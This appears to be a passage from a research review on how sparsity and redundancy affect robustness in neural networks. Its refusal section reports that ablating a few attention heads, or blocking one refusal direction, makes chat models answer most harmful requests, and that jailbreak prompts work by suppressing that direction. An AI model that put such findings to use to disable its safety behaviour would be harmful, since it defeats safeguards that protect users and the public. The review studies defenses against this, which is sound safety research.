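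The Jacobian also cannot explain the results for corruptions, since a network that is more sensitive to small changes might be expected to do worse on corrupted images too. Leavitt and Morcos therefore measured how strongly each unit responds to small changes in an image, and how much this sensitivity varies from one image to another. Sensitivity varied more in selective networks, where a perturbation that strongly affects a unit on one image may hardly affect it on the next. Units in less selective networks were more consistently sensitive, so an attacker may be able to push more of them at once.

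Leavitt and Morcos also counted the principal components (independent directions) needed to describe how a perturbation changed each layer's activations. In early layers, adversarial changes occupied more directions than natural corruptions did, and both occupied more directions in less selective networks. In the earlier version, they based this comparison on one attack and one type of corruption per dataset, so other choices might give a different gap. The measurements help explain less selective networks' weakness under attack more than their robustness to corruption, for which there is little more than a correlation.

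Leavitt and Morcos found the same association when they changed robustness instead of selectivity. Adversarial training with PGD made units more selective, and stronger attacks in training increased the effect. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered images, made units less selective, by about as much as setting *α* between −0.1 and −0.2 did.

### Sparse principal components

Later work has varied other kinds of sparsity. In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) placed a fixed linear layer in front of a classifier and varied how many pixels each of the layer's outputs depends on, using either ordinary or sparse principal component analysis (PCA). Ordinary PCA replaces the pixels with a smaller number of weighted sums, called components, that preserve as much of the variation between images as possible. Each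 component usually gives some weight to nearly every pixel. Sparse PCA sets most of these weights to zero. In the experiments on MNIST digits, it kept about 5% of the weights in each component.

If the classifier on top is linear, the two layers together amount to a single list of pixel weights, *v*. Let the margin *m* be the amount by which the score favours the right class. As in the 25-feature example, a per-pixel budget of *ε* lowers the margin by at most *ε* times the sum of the absolute weights, so the answer cannot change as long as

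*ε* < *m* / (|*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With a margin of 2 and absolute weights that sum to 10, no attack that changes each pixel by less than 0.2 can succeed. For an L2 budget, the divisor is the length of *v* instead.

Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity reduces both divisors. This is plausible for per-pixel attacks. A component of length 1 that gives equal weight to all 784 pixels of a digit has weights of 1/28, which sum to 28, so changing every pixel by 0.1 can change the component's value by 2.8. If a component of the same length gives equal weight to only 39 pixels, its weights sum to about 6.2, and the same attack can change its value by only 0.62.

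The argument is weaker for L2 attacks, because both components have length 1 and an L2 attack can move them equally far. The paper also requires ordinary components to be perpendicular but lets sparse ones overlap, as long as each has length 1. Under these definitions, the paper's general bound on the effect of an L2 attack is never tighter for the sparse components, so any certified gain must come from the particular classifier or from larger margins.

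The experiments used 100 to 200 components followed by a small nonlinear network, to which the exact guarantee does not apply. Clean accuracy was nearly the same for both kinds of component. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.1 per pixel on MNIST, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary components but stayed above 95% with sparse ones. At 0.2, it was close to chance with ordinary components and about 70% with sparse ones. The gap was larger under attacks with several steps. Sparse components also did better at telling photographs of airplanes from those of frogs.

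The advantage was smaller under L2 attacks, as the calculation suggests. But the stated budgets went no higher than 0.2 for either kind of attack, and changing every MNIST pixel by 0.2 is a change of 5.6 in L2, so the L2 attacks were much weaker. The advantage was also smaller under an attack that uses only the network's output probabilities. Some of the larger advantage may therefore come from gradients that are harder to exploit, although attacks without gradients are often weaker anyway.

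### Monosemantic features and noisy images

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds in image networks trained by contrastive learning. This method trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image and different ones to different images.

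They obtained monosemantic features in two ways. The first was to train a network while allowing no negative values in its final representation, which made most values zero and left each dimension responding mainly to one class. The second was to train a sparse autoencoder on the representation of an ordinary network. They then trained a linear classifier on each set of features, using clean images from 100 ImageNet classes, and tested the classifiers on altered images.

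Both kinds of monosemantic feature gave higher accuracy than ordinary features under random noise and real-world shifts in the images, and the advantage grew with the strength of the noise. The three classifiers were almost equally accurate on clean images, at 66.2% to 66.8%, so a higher starting accuracy does not explain the advantage. The largest improvement in the study, from 34.4% to 48.1%, occurred when 90% of the training labels were wrong, which tests how well a classifier learns from bad data rather than how it handles changed inputs.

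A small model with two concepts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, suggests one reason for the advantage. The monosemantic feature is *x*₁ and the polysemantic feature is *x*₁ − *x*₂. The polysemantic feature separates the classes better on clean data because it contains information about both concepts. But if both inputs have independent noise of the same size, the noise in *x*₁ − *x*₂ is √2 times as large as in *x*₁. Zhang and colleagues prove that the monosemantic feature separates the classes better when enough labels are wrong, and they report a similar effect for noisy inputs. In a larger model with 40 concepts and 20 dimensions, polysemantic features gave higher accuracy on clean data and lower accuracy on noisy data.

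This seems to contradict the finding that networks with less selective units are more robust to corrupted images. The results may differ because Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity in all the layers before the last, while Zhang and colleagues changed only the final representation. Their sparse autoencoder left the network itself unchanged. It also kept only the strongest activations, which could remove small amounts of noise regardless of what the features represent. The experiments do not separate the effect of this filtering from the benefit of having one concept per feature.

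### Pruned weights and silent neurons

Older studies of pruning, which removes weights by setting them to zero, disagree about its effect on robustness. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) found that pruning made linear classifiers more resistant to per-pixel attacks but not to L2 attacks. Moderate pruning made nonlinear networks more resistant to both, but further pruning made them more vulnerable, sometimes before their clean accuracy fell. For example, a digit classifier with 99% of its weights removed scored 68% under FGSM, compared with 79% for the dense version, and an L2 attack could fool it with an average change of 1.74 instead of 2.72. The paper cites two studies from the same period that reached opposite conclusions about pruning. If those studies removed different proportions of the weights, a rise and then a fall in robustness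 as pruning increases could explain some of the disagreement.

Guo and colleagues found a similar curve for activations when they trained networks to keep more neurons at zero. In a digit classifier with two hidden layers, accuracy under FGSM attack was 29% when 45% of the neurons feeding the output layer were at zero. It rose to 40% with 76% at zero, then fell to 21% with 95% at zero. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 98% throughout.

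### Extra heads and a spurious cue

Adding heads or layers to a small transformer gives it more room to learn competing rules. *When Data Imbalance Helps* tests whether the extra room helps the model overcome a spurious cue. The model receives five whole numbers from 0 to 19 and must decide whether their sum is odd or even. The cue is whether the largest number is odd or even, which gives the right answer in a chosen share of the training examples. In the main test set the cue is always wrong, so a model that relies on it scores close to zero. A run succeeds if the model gets all 2,048 test examples right at any of the regular checks during training.

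The table gives the number of successful runs out of 30.

| Model | Shortcut right in 50% of training examples | Shortcut right in 70% | Shortcut right in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two layers, one head per layer | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Two layers, two heads per layer | 0 | 13 | 23 |

Models with one layer and one head almost never learned the true rule when the shortcut was useful, but a third of them learned it when the shortcut was right only half the time. Two-layer models instead did better when the shortcut was more reliable. The proposed explanation is that a model's loss soon falls almost to zero on the examples where the shortcut works, so these produce little gradient. The few examples where it fails then have the most influence on further learning.

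With a 90% shortcut, in models with two layers and two heads per layer, the gradient from examples that contradicted the shortcut was about 17 times as large as the gradient from the other examples. In models with one layer and one head, it was still about 9 times as large, but none of these models learned the rule, so a strong training signal was not enough on its own.

The earlier averages of 960 and 3,226 epochs come from the two-layer models with a 90% shortcut. They measure when the first rule-following head appeared, not when the model succeeded on the whole test set. The runs varied widely, but the difference between the averages is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The average for models with one head per layer leaves out three runs in which no such head appeared. The difference between the success rates of 23 and 16 out of 30 could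 be due to chance.

The study did not intervene in training to test whether one head takes the shortcut and leaves the other free. Any such division of labour does not seem to last. When the two-layer models first got the whole test set right, 96% to 100% of their heads counted as following the true rule.

The second head provides spare capacity during training, so a different computation can develop there over many weight updates. A backup name mover, by contrast, compensates at run time, within one forward pass. A head that another head could fully replace would fail the test for a rule-following head, because the test requires accuracy to fall when the head is ablated. Nearly all heads passed this test when the models first succeeded, so few of them can have been fully replaceable at that point.

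More capacity did not help on every task. In one task, the models had to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 3, and the shortcut was to give the remainder after dividing only the largest number by 3. Models with one layer and one head succeeded in up to 15 of 30 runs, while no two-layer configuration succeeded in more than 8.

### Sparsity and causal effect

A network can have sparse weights or activations without being concentrated in the sense that ablation measures. Class selectivity is a third quantity, because a unit's selectivity index does not depend on how many other units do the same job. Ten units that respond only to dogs each have an index of 1, even if the network could recognise dogs with any one of them alone.

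An invented example shows how much these quantities can diverge. Three networks each compute a score by summing the outputs of up to ten neurons that take input from a 100-pixel image. Every active neuron weights its pixels equally, and all three networks give the same score on the ordinary image.

| Network | Effective number of neurons | Score lost when one active neuron is ablated | Score lost when the worst ten pixels are blanked |
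|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron reads all 100 pixels | 1 | 100% | 10% |
| Ten neurons each read ten different pixels | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| Ten neurons all read the same ten pixels | 10 | 10% | 100% |

The two ten-neuron networks have equally sparse weights, the same number of active neurons and the same response to ablation, but blanking ten pixels can remove the whole score in one and only a tenth of it in the other. The single-neuron network fails when that neuron is ablated, but it is as robust to blanked pixels as the more robust of the ten-neuron networks.

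The experiment by Leavitt and Morcos is still the most informative of these, because the same change in training had opposite effects on robustness to corrupted and attacked images. A general improvement or decline in the networks could not easily produce that pattern, so it is good evidence that training for or against class selectivity affects robustness in convolutional image classifiers. To connect the result to circuits, researchers would have to ablate units in the same networks and check whether the more selective networks depend on fewer units. Randomly dropping attention heads while a language model learns to refuse harmful requests is a more direct way to change how many components a behaviour depends on.

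## Experiments that spread refusal over more components

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons and other harms. A model that refuses a direct request may still comply with an adversarial prompt, which is designed to get the answer the model would otherwise withhold. Refusal has become the main test of whether concentration makes a behaviour fragile, partly because it is easy to measure. An automated judge can classify each response as harmful or harmless, so researchers can compare the rate of harmful responses after removing components with the rate after changing the prompt. Refusal is also a useful test because its failures have practical consequences and there is some evidence that it depends on few components.

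Leavitt and Morcos found that image classifiers with less selective units were more vulnerable to attack. Researchers who work on refusal have mostly started by expecting the opposite, that spreading refusal over more components will make it harder to defeat.

### How concentrated refusal is

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, removed attention heads from four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B began to answer harmful requests with 50 of its 1,024 heads removed. In Llama 2, several heads ranked among the most important for each of 50 harmful requests. But removing many heads also damages a model in other ways. With 200 heads removed, 46% of Qwen 7B's responses were statements that it did not understand the request, while none were with 50 removed.

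Refusal can also be concentrated in a direction, which is a fixed pattern across the dimensions of the residual stream. Many heads and neurons may contribute to this pattern. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) blocked a single direction linked to refusal. The rate of harmful responses to plain requests rose from 2.5% to 92% in Llama 3 8B and from 1.5% to 60% in Gemma 2 9B.

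Refusal is more concentrated in some models than in others. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) removed the 1% of components that ranked highest for refusal and then used adversarial prompts. Harmful responses rose from 25% to 98% in Llama 3, but only from 46% to 60% in Llama 2.

These experiments all test removal. There is weaker evidence that adversarial prompts succeed because refusal is concentrated in a few components. Huang and colleagues found that the eight most influential heads contributed less to refusal under adversarial prompts than under plain harmful requests. But the signal for refusal would probably be weaker in any model that complied, however many heads carried it.

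Coalson and Hong provide more direct evidence from a version of Gemma 2 9B with extra safety training. One type of adversarial prompt reduced the activity of the model's refusal direction by 96% and produced harmful responses 82% of the time. Restoring that direction lowered the rate to 0%, while adding a random direction of the same size left it at 80%. Losing this one direction may therefore have caused the failures. However, adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it could have overridden a different cause of the failures.

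### Attention-head dropout

Huang and colleagues trained the four models further with attention-head dropout, which switches off whole heads at random. They minimised

loss = 0.2 × *L*(harmful requests, with dropout) + 0.8 × *L*(ordinary requests, without dropout)

where *L* is the average negative log-probability of the target response, which falls as the model makes that response more likely. On harmful requests, each head had a 50% chance of being off, and the outputs of the remaining heads doubled to keep the expected total the same. The targets were the model's own earlier responses to 256 harmful requests and to a set of ordinary ones.

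The table shows results averaged over four types of adversarial prompt. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that a model refuses, and MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Harmful responses, before → after | Highest rate for one type, after | Over-refusal, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72% → 0.2% | 0.7% | 79.1% → 81.1% | 46.4% → 45.6% |
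| Llama 3 8B | 94% → 0.3% | 1.3% | 62.6% → 60.2% | 65.0% → 63.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 95% → 1% | 2% | 54.3% → 54.2% | 54.2% → 53.2% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 94% → 8% | 21% | 14.5% → 13.3% | 69.9% → 70.0% |

For one type of prompt, harmful responses fell from 71% to 0% in Llama 2 and from 100% to 21% in Qwen 2. The models lost little general ability; the largest drop on any of seven tests was 2.5 percentage points. Harmful responses also rose more slowly when the researchers removed heads from the retrained models, so the method seems to have spread refusal over more heads.

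It is less clear that the spreading caused the improvement under adversarial prompts. Huang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same data without dropout, and they do not state whether they generated new adversarial prompts for the retrained models. Prompts optimised against the original weights could fail simply because the weights had changed.

Dropout could also have helped without creating redundancy. Training repeated the same 256 harmful requests ten times, and dropout is a standard way to stop a network from memorising a small dataset. Huang and colleagues report that dropout rates of 10% and 30% could lead to overfitting and a noticeable loss of general ability. The higher rate may therefore have worked partly by helping the models generalise to new requests.

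### Distributed Safety Alignment

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, used a similar method on the neurons in MLP blocks. Their method, Distributed Safety Alignment, keeps the 8,000 neurons that contribute most to refusal switched off throughout training. It also randomly drops 15% of the remaining activations, so that refusal does not settle in another small group. The objective is

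loss = *L*(harmful requests) + 0.5 × *L*(ordinary requests)

with both kinds of perturbation applied to both kinds of request. All the neurons work normally again after training.

The objective contains no explicit penalty on concentration, but Xie and colleagues show that dropout creates one. Let *cⱼ* be the contribution of neuron *j* to the margin by which the model favours refusal. Dropout at rate *p*, with the surviving activations scaled up to compensate, leaves the average margin unchanged but makes it vary:

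variance = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (*c*₁² + *c*₂² + … + *cₙ*²)

A fall in the margin raises the loss more than an equal rise lowers it, so this variation increases the average loss. Suppose the contributions add up to 4. If one neuron supplies the whole total, the sum of squares is 16, and at a dropout rate of 15% the variance is 2.8. With four equal neurons the variance is 0.7, and with a hundred it is 0.03. When all contributions are positive, the sum of squares equals the Herfindahl index times the square of the total. For a given margin, dropout therefore penalises the same index that researchers can use to measure concentration.

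This argument applies to failures that affect neurons independently. If an adversarial prompt causes a common-cause failure by halving every contribution at once, the margin falls from 4 to 2 whether it comes from one neuron or a hundred.

Xie and colleagues tested only removing components. They ranked the neurons again in each model, removed about 3,700 of them, and counted harmful responses to 313 requests. Across nine language models, the original versions gave 62 to 279 harmful responses, and the retrained versions gave 3 to 37. In Qwen2.5 7B, the count fell from 279 to 9. The method was less reliable in two models that also accept images. For one of them, LLaVA 1.5 7B, the count on a set of unsafe images fell only from 243 to 231.

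General ability did not decline. Qwen2.5 7B improved from 59.2% to 62.6% on school science questions and from 73.6% to 80.7% on mathematics problems, which suggests that the additional training affected more than refusal. Over-refusal rose from 4.0% to 4.8% in this model and from 3.2% to 3.6% in Llama 3.2 3B.

A lower count of harmful responses is not always an improvement. When Xie and colleagues kept only 1,000 neurons switched off during training, Qwen2.5 7B gave no harmful responses after the main removal test, but it answered only 32.5% of benign requests. They chose 8,000 partly by comparing results on the same removal tests they report, so the figure of 9 may be slightly optimistic.

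Refusal in the retrained Qwen2.5 7B was spread over many more neurons. To weaken it to a fixed threshold, the researchers had to remove 8,004 neurons, compared with 183 in the original model. But blocking a single direction still produced 289 harmful responses out of 313, close to the original's 299. In Llama 3.2 3B, the same test produced 17 harmful responses from the retrained model and 133 from the original. Spreading a behaviour over thousands of neurons does not necessarily create redundancy if those neurons all contribute to the same direction.

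### Fail-closed alignment

Coalson and Hong instead tried to create several directions that could each trigger refusal. They call the goal fail-closed alignment, after safety systems that default to a safe state when a part fails. Training runs for ten rounds. In each round, the researchers identify another direction on which refusal depends, block it together with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse without them. The objective in round *k* is

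loss = *L*(harmful requests, directions 1 to *k* blocked) + *D*(original model, new model)

where *D* measures how far the new model's predictions on ordinary requests have moved from the original model's. For Llama 2, which already refused many harmless requests, Coalson and Hong replaced the second term with training on suitable answers.

The table shows average results for six types of adversarial prompt. For three of these types, Coalson and Hong optimised new prompts against each retrained model, and the third column gives the highest rate among those three types.

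| Model | Harmful responses, before → after | Highest rate with adapted prompts | Over-refusal, before → after | General accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 4.0% | 28% → 54% | 58.5% → 57.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 1.5% | 2% → 8% | 61.2% → 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 3.0% | 2% → 12% | 61.2% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 3.0% | 0% → 24% | 67.5% → 67.1% |
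| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 2.0% | 6% → 4% | 68.4% → 68.0% |

The rates remained low with adapted prompts, so the gains do not depend on outdated prompts. General accuracy barely changed, but over-refusal increased in four of the five models. The over-refusal figures are imprecise because they come from only 50 borderline requests, but the increases for Llama 2 and Gemma 2 9B are too large to ignore. All five models still answered at least 96% of 1,000 ordinary requests.

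The protection also had limits. The retrained Gemma 2 9B still gave harmful responses to 21.5% of one type of unadapted prompt, down from 82% for the original. When the adversary could make 7,200 attempts per request, the success rate fell from 98% to 14% for Llama 2 and from 82% to 12% for Gemma 2 2B. In a test that gave the adversary more control than a prompt allows, the retrained Llama 3 8B still produced harmful responses more than 83% of the time.

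Coalson and Hong checked whether refusal in Llama 3 8B had become redundant. Artificially adding any one of three of the ten directions made the model refuse over 90% of harmless requests. Blocking all ten raised harmful responses only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model whose training had blocked only the latest direction in each round, blocking all ten raised the rate from 0% to 97%. Both models had learned several directions that could trigger refusal, but only the first model could still refuse without them.

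Five of the ten redundant directions were clearly active on harmful requests, and adversarial prompts weakened all five, though not equally. One type of prompt reduced their activity by 10–15%. Two other types reduced activity by 53–58% in the first two directions and by 25–45% in the next three. The directions therefore share some weaknesses, but enough of the signal usually remained for the model to refuse.

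### How much extra training explains

All three methods give the model more practice at refusing, which could improve robustness even if refusal stayed equally concentrated. In the clearest check of this, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on the same data without perturbations, and also with only one of the two kinds. After neurons were removed, these versions gave between 21 and 38 harmful responses, compared with 279 for the original model and 9 for the full method. Training without perturbations therefore achieved at least 241 of the full method's reduction of 270, or 89%, even though redundancy should be especially useful when neurons are removed. But Xie and colleagues do not report how concentrated refusal was in the comparison models, so training without perturbations may also have spread it to some extent.

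Coalson and Hong tested another method that trains on additional examples of refusal without blocking any directions, though they did not include an equivalent comparison on their own data. This method lowered the average rate of harmful responses under adversarial prompts to 2.2% in both Llama 2 and Llama 3 and 2.6% in Gemma 2 2B, close to the results of fail-closed training. It worked less well in Qwen2.5 14B, where the rate was 9.0%, and in Gemma 2 9B, where the rate fell only from 47.5% to 39.6%. More examples of refusal can account for most of the improvement from fail-closed training in some models, but apparently not in all.

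The best evidence that redundancy itself helps comes from two versions of fail-closed training that used the same data. Averaged over four types of adversarial prompt, the original Gemma 2 2B gave harmful responses 54.8% of the time. From the reported figures, the rate was roughly 8% after training that blocked only the latest direction, and 1.7%, about a fifth of that, after training that blocked every earlier direction.

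This comparison has two weaknesses. The evidence that the two versions differ in redundancy comes from Llama 3 8B, while the comparison of their resistance to adversarial prompts comes from Gemma 2 2B. Blocking more directions also makes the training task harder, which might strengthen refusal in ways unrelated to redundancy.

Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activations during training and teaches it to refuse anyway, but does not try to create separate directions. Its average rate of harmful responses across the five models was 2.1%, compared with 1.6% for fail-closed training, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.051). But models trained with the two methods reacted very differently when Coalson and Hong blocked a single direction.

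| Model and training | Harmful responses, adversarial prompts | Harmful responses, one direction blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 10.9% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial | 2.0% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, fail-closed | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 40.9% | 91.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, latent adversarial | 3.3% | 56.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, fail-closed | 1.1% | 0% |

In both cases, latent adversarial training produced a model that resisted adversarial prompts well but still depended heavily on one direction. These results show that a model can become much more robust to changed inputs without much redundancy, although redundancy may also help.

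### Strengthening the existing components

If concentration causes fragility, strengthening the few components that already carry refusal should not help much. Chu and colleagues tried strengthening them in six models without further training. They doubled the output of the 3% of attention heads most involved in detecting harmful requests and the 3% most involved in producing refusals. In some models, they also multiplied the output of the 1% of neurons most involved in refusal by 1.5. They then generated new adversarial prompts against each modified model.

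| Model | Harmful responses, before → after | Over-refusal, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 23% → 2% | 38.8% → 45.3% | 66.6% → 63.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 47% → 13% | 69.4% → 64.2% | 47.6% → 43.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% → 38% | 31.6% → 48.3% | 59.1% → 55.8% |
| Guanaco 7B | 90% → 82% | 19.7% → 26.2% | 33.8% → 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70% → 30% | 18.8% → 28.0% | 74.0% → 71.3% |
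| Qwen3 4B | 47% → 11% | 26.1% → 35.9% | 72.6% → 69.2% |

The rate of harmful responses fell in every model, from 57% to 29% on average. The improvement was smaller than in the training experiments, but those used different adversarial prompts and models. Over-refusal rose in five of the six models, so part of the improvement probably came from the models refusing more in general.

Chu and colleagues did not measure concentration after the change, but doubling the strongest contributions would normally increase it. Suppose one head adds 4 to the margin for refusal and four others add 1 each. The total is 8, and the effective number of components is 3.2. Doubling the strong head's output raises the total to 12 and lowers the effective number to 2.1. An adversarial prompt that lowers the margin by 10 would make the original network comply, but not the more concentrated one.

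The training methods may also work partly by increasing this margin. Distributed Safety Alignment and fail-closed alignment train a model to refuse while its usual neurons or directions are off, then turn them back on after training, so the finished model may have both the old signal and the new one. Head dropout can have a similar effect, because a model that must refuse with a random half of its heads missing needs some spare margin. To isolate the effect of redundancy, researchers would need to compare models that favour refusal equally strongly but spread it over different numbers of components, which none of these studies does.

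Strengthening a few components improves refusal only up to a point. When Chu and colleagues multiplied the output of the top 5% of detection and refusal heads by four, Llama 3 gave harmful responses to 99% of one set of adversarial prompts, up from 28%.

The circuit's layout may also limit how much spare refusal heads can help. Chu and colleagues gave models harmful requests but replaced the detection heads' output with their output on matching harmless requests. In five of the six models, this removed 20–35% of the difference in the refusal heads' activity between harmful and harmless requests, but in Llama 3 it removed less than 1%. Where refusal heads depend on the same detection heads, a prompt that misleads those detection heads can weaken all of those refusal heads at once. This is consistent with a May 2026 finding that refusal survived the removal of attention heads but not their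 misdirection.

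## Experiments that train for robustness and then inspect the circuit

The refusal experiments changed how many components carry a behaviour and then tested whether it survived altered prompts. Other experiments train a network to withstand altered inputs and then examine how its internal organisation has changed. In the linear model of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training made the classifier ignore its many weak features and rely on a single strong one. This suggests that such training does not increase redundancy, although we might expect it to if redundancy is a good defence against altered inputs.

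### Seven models from one checkpoint

The most detailed experiment of this kind on a language model is *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, a preprint by Adam Elimadi from September 2026. Elimadi first tried training from scratch, but the ordinary model chose the right name in only 55.4% of the Mary-and-John sentences, little better than chance. Elimadi then started from the released version of GPT-2 small, which scores 99.7%, and continued training seven copies of it on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. One copy, the standard model, received ordinary training. The other six received adversarial training, which minimises

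loss = (1 − *α*) × *L*(clean text) + *α* × *L*(attacked text)

where *L* is the average negative log-probability of the next token and *α* is 0.2 or 0.5.

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the attack alters token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input. For each token, it starts from a random point within an L2 budget and takes ten steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If a step goes beyond the budget, the attack moves the vector back to the boundary. The budget was 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average length of an embedding. Combining these three budgets with two values of *α* gave six models. The altered vectors generally don't correspond to real words, so resistance to this attack is not the same as resistance to typing errors or misleading sentences.

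### Checks on robustness and competence

A model can resist a weak attack and still fail under a stronger one. In the failed attempt to train from scratch, a model trained against a one-step attack had a loss of 1.20 under that attack and 24.70 under the ten-step attack. For the later models, Elimadi required the losses under the two attacks to differ by no more than 0.10 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Four of the six adversarially trained models met this requirement.

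Elimadi chose the most robust of these four for the main comparison. On web text not used to train the models, the ten-step attack raised the standard model's loss by 1.642 nats and the robust model's by 0.362. This means that, on geometric average, the attack divided the probability of the correct next token by about 5.2 in the standard model and 1.4 in the robust one.

All seven models chose the right name in 99.4% to 99.6% of the Mary-and-John sentences. The models could still differ in how strongly they favour the right name, but the measure of circuit size partly corrects for this by dividing by each model's own logit difference. The models were less well matched on a second task, completing a phrase such as "from 1732 to 17" with a later year. The probability of later years minus that of earlier ones was 0.671 in the standard model and 0.442 in the robust one. A smaller circuit for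 this task could simply reflect a weaker behaviour.

Elimadi measured robustness on general web text but accuracy on unaltered name prompts. The experiment therefore compares the name circuits of a more robust and a less robust model, but it does not show how much more robust the behaviour on name prompts became.

### What a sparse autoencoder measures

Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, a sparse autoencoder looks for better units. It converts an activation vector *x* into a longer list of feature strengths *z*, then uses that list to rebuild the vector:

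*z* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

*x*′ = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *zₙdₙ*

Each *dⱼ* is a direction the autoencoder learns, and *zⱼ* is the strength of that feature in the current activation. Training minimises the squared distance between *x* and *x*′ while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Suppose the learned directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third alone. The sparsity requirement favours the latter because it uses only one feature.

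Elimadi trained separate autoencoders on the standard and robust models, using the residual stream as it enters block 8 of 12. Each autoencoder describes the stream's 768 dimensions with 12,288 possible features, about 32 of which are active on an average token. The robust model's autoencoder had a 2.65% lower reconstruction error. On the name task, 1,196 of its features were active at the relevant positions, 26% fewer than the 1,612 for the standard model.

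The fall appeared with all three random seeds for the autoencoders. The number of active features also declined steadily across the seven models as resistance to the attack increased. These results are consistent with a measure that needs no autoencoder, which showed that variation in the residual stream was more concentrated in its largest directions in the more robust models.

On the name task, the robust model uses fewer active features than the standard one, but the effect is spread about as unevenly among them. Reaching 90% of the estimated effect took 276 features in the robust model, or 23.1% of those active, compared with 343, or 21.3%, in the standard one.

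In Elimadi's earlier toy networks, adversarial training removed features too weak to survive an attack. The same may have happened in GPT-2, but the comparison cannot confirm it because Elimadi trained the two autoencoders separately. A feature in one has no known counterpart in the other, and several old features could have merged into one. Bereska and colleagues also warn that an autoencoder with a larger dictionary can split one feature into several. Comparing dictionaries of equal size, as Elimadi did, is safer than treating either count as the true number of features.

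Results from one layer may also not hold for the rest of the network. In a ResNet-18 image classifier, Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the effective number of features by up to 50% in early layers but increased it as much as fourfold in late ones.

### Circuit size depends on the target

To compare the circuits themselves, Elimadi ranked each model's edges with EAP-IG. The table gives the resulting faithfulness *F*(*k*) on 200 name prompts.

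| Edges kept | *F*, standard model | *F*, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At a target of 70%, the standard model needs 512 edges and the robust model needs 1,000. Both need 1,000 at 85%. At 90%, the standard model needs 4,000 and the robust model still needs 1,000. At 95%, the standard model needs 16,000 and the robust model needs 2,000. The robust model has a smaller set of features, but its circuit is smaller only at the 90% and 95% targets.

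### Why the standard model's curve flattens

The standard model's faithfulness rises by 0.04 between 1,000 and 8,000 edges and by 0.07 over the next 8,000, even though those edges rank lower. If the ranking were correct and every edge contributed separately and positively, each group would add less per edge than the group before it. So either the ranking is wrong in places, or the edges cancel or depend on one another.

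Cancellation is a likely cause. Elimadi ranked edges by the absolute value of their scores, so the circuit includes edges that favour the wrong name as well as edges that favour the right one. If 100 new edges each add 0.001 to faithfulness and 90 others each subtract 0.001, faithfulness rises by only 0.01. Elimadi suggests the same cause for the negative faithfulness of some very small circuits.

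Some edges may also have no effect when they are first added to the circuit. An edge into an attention head cannot affect the output until the circuit includes an edge out of that head, which may rank thousands of places lower. When Elimadi selected edges so that they always formed connected paths, the circuits became more faithful overall.

Redundancy could also contribute to the plateau. Chen and colleagues point out that gradient-based methods can miss OR gates entirely. EAP-IG reduces this problem but still splits the score among interchangeable edges. Suppose two edges rise together from 0 to 1 and feed a component whose output is their sum, capped at 1. The output stops rising when each edge reaches 0.5, so each gets a score of 0.5, while a single edge would get 1. With ten such edges, each would get 0.1. A function with many copies can therefore rank low and enter the circuit late.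 If this is the main reason for the plateau, the standard model has more redundancy than the robust one.

### How firm the comparison is

Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, roughly doubling from one to the next. A reported size of 4,000 therefore means that the curve reached the target above 2,000 and at or below 4,000. The true ratio between the two models' circuit sizes could be from 2 to about 8 at the 90% target, and from 4 to 16 at the 95% target.

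The 95% result also depends on using the smallest circuit that reaches the target. The robust model reaches 0.97 with 2,000 edges but falls back to 0.92 with 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% at every larger size tested, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the standard model 16,000, a ratio of 2 instead of 8. The 90% result does not have this problem because the robust model stays above 90% from 1,000 edges onward. However, the two models differ by only 0.04 in faithfulness at 1,000 edges, and this small gap leads to a large difference in circuit size because the standard model's curve is flat.

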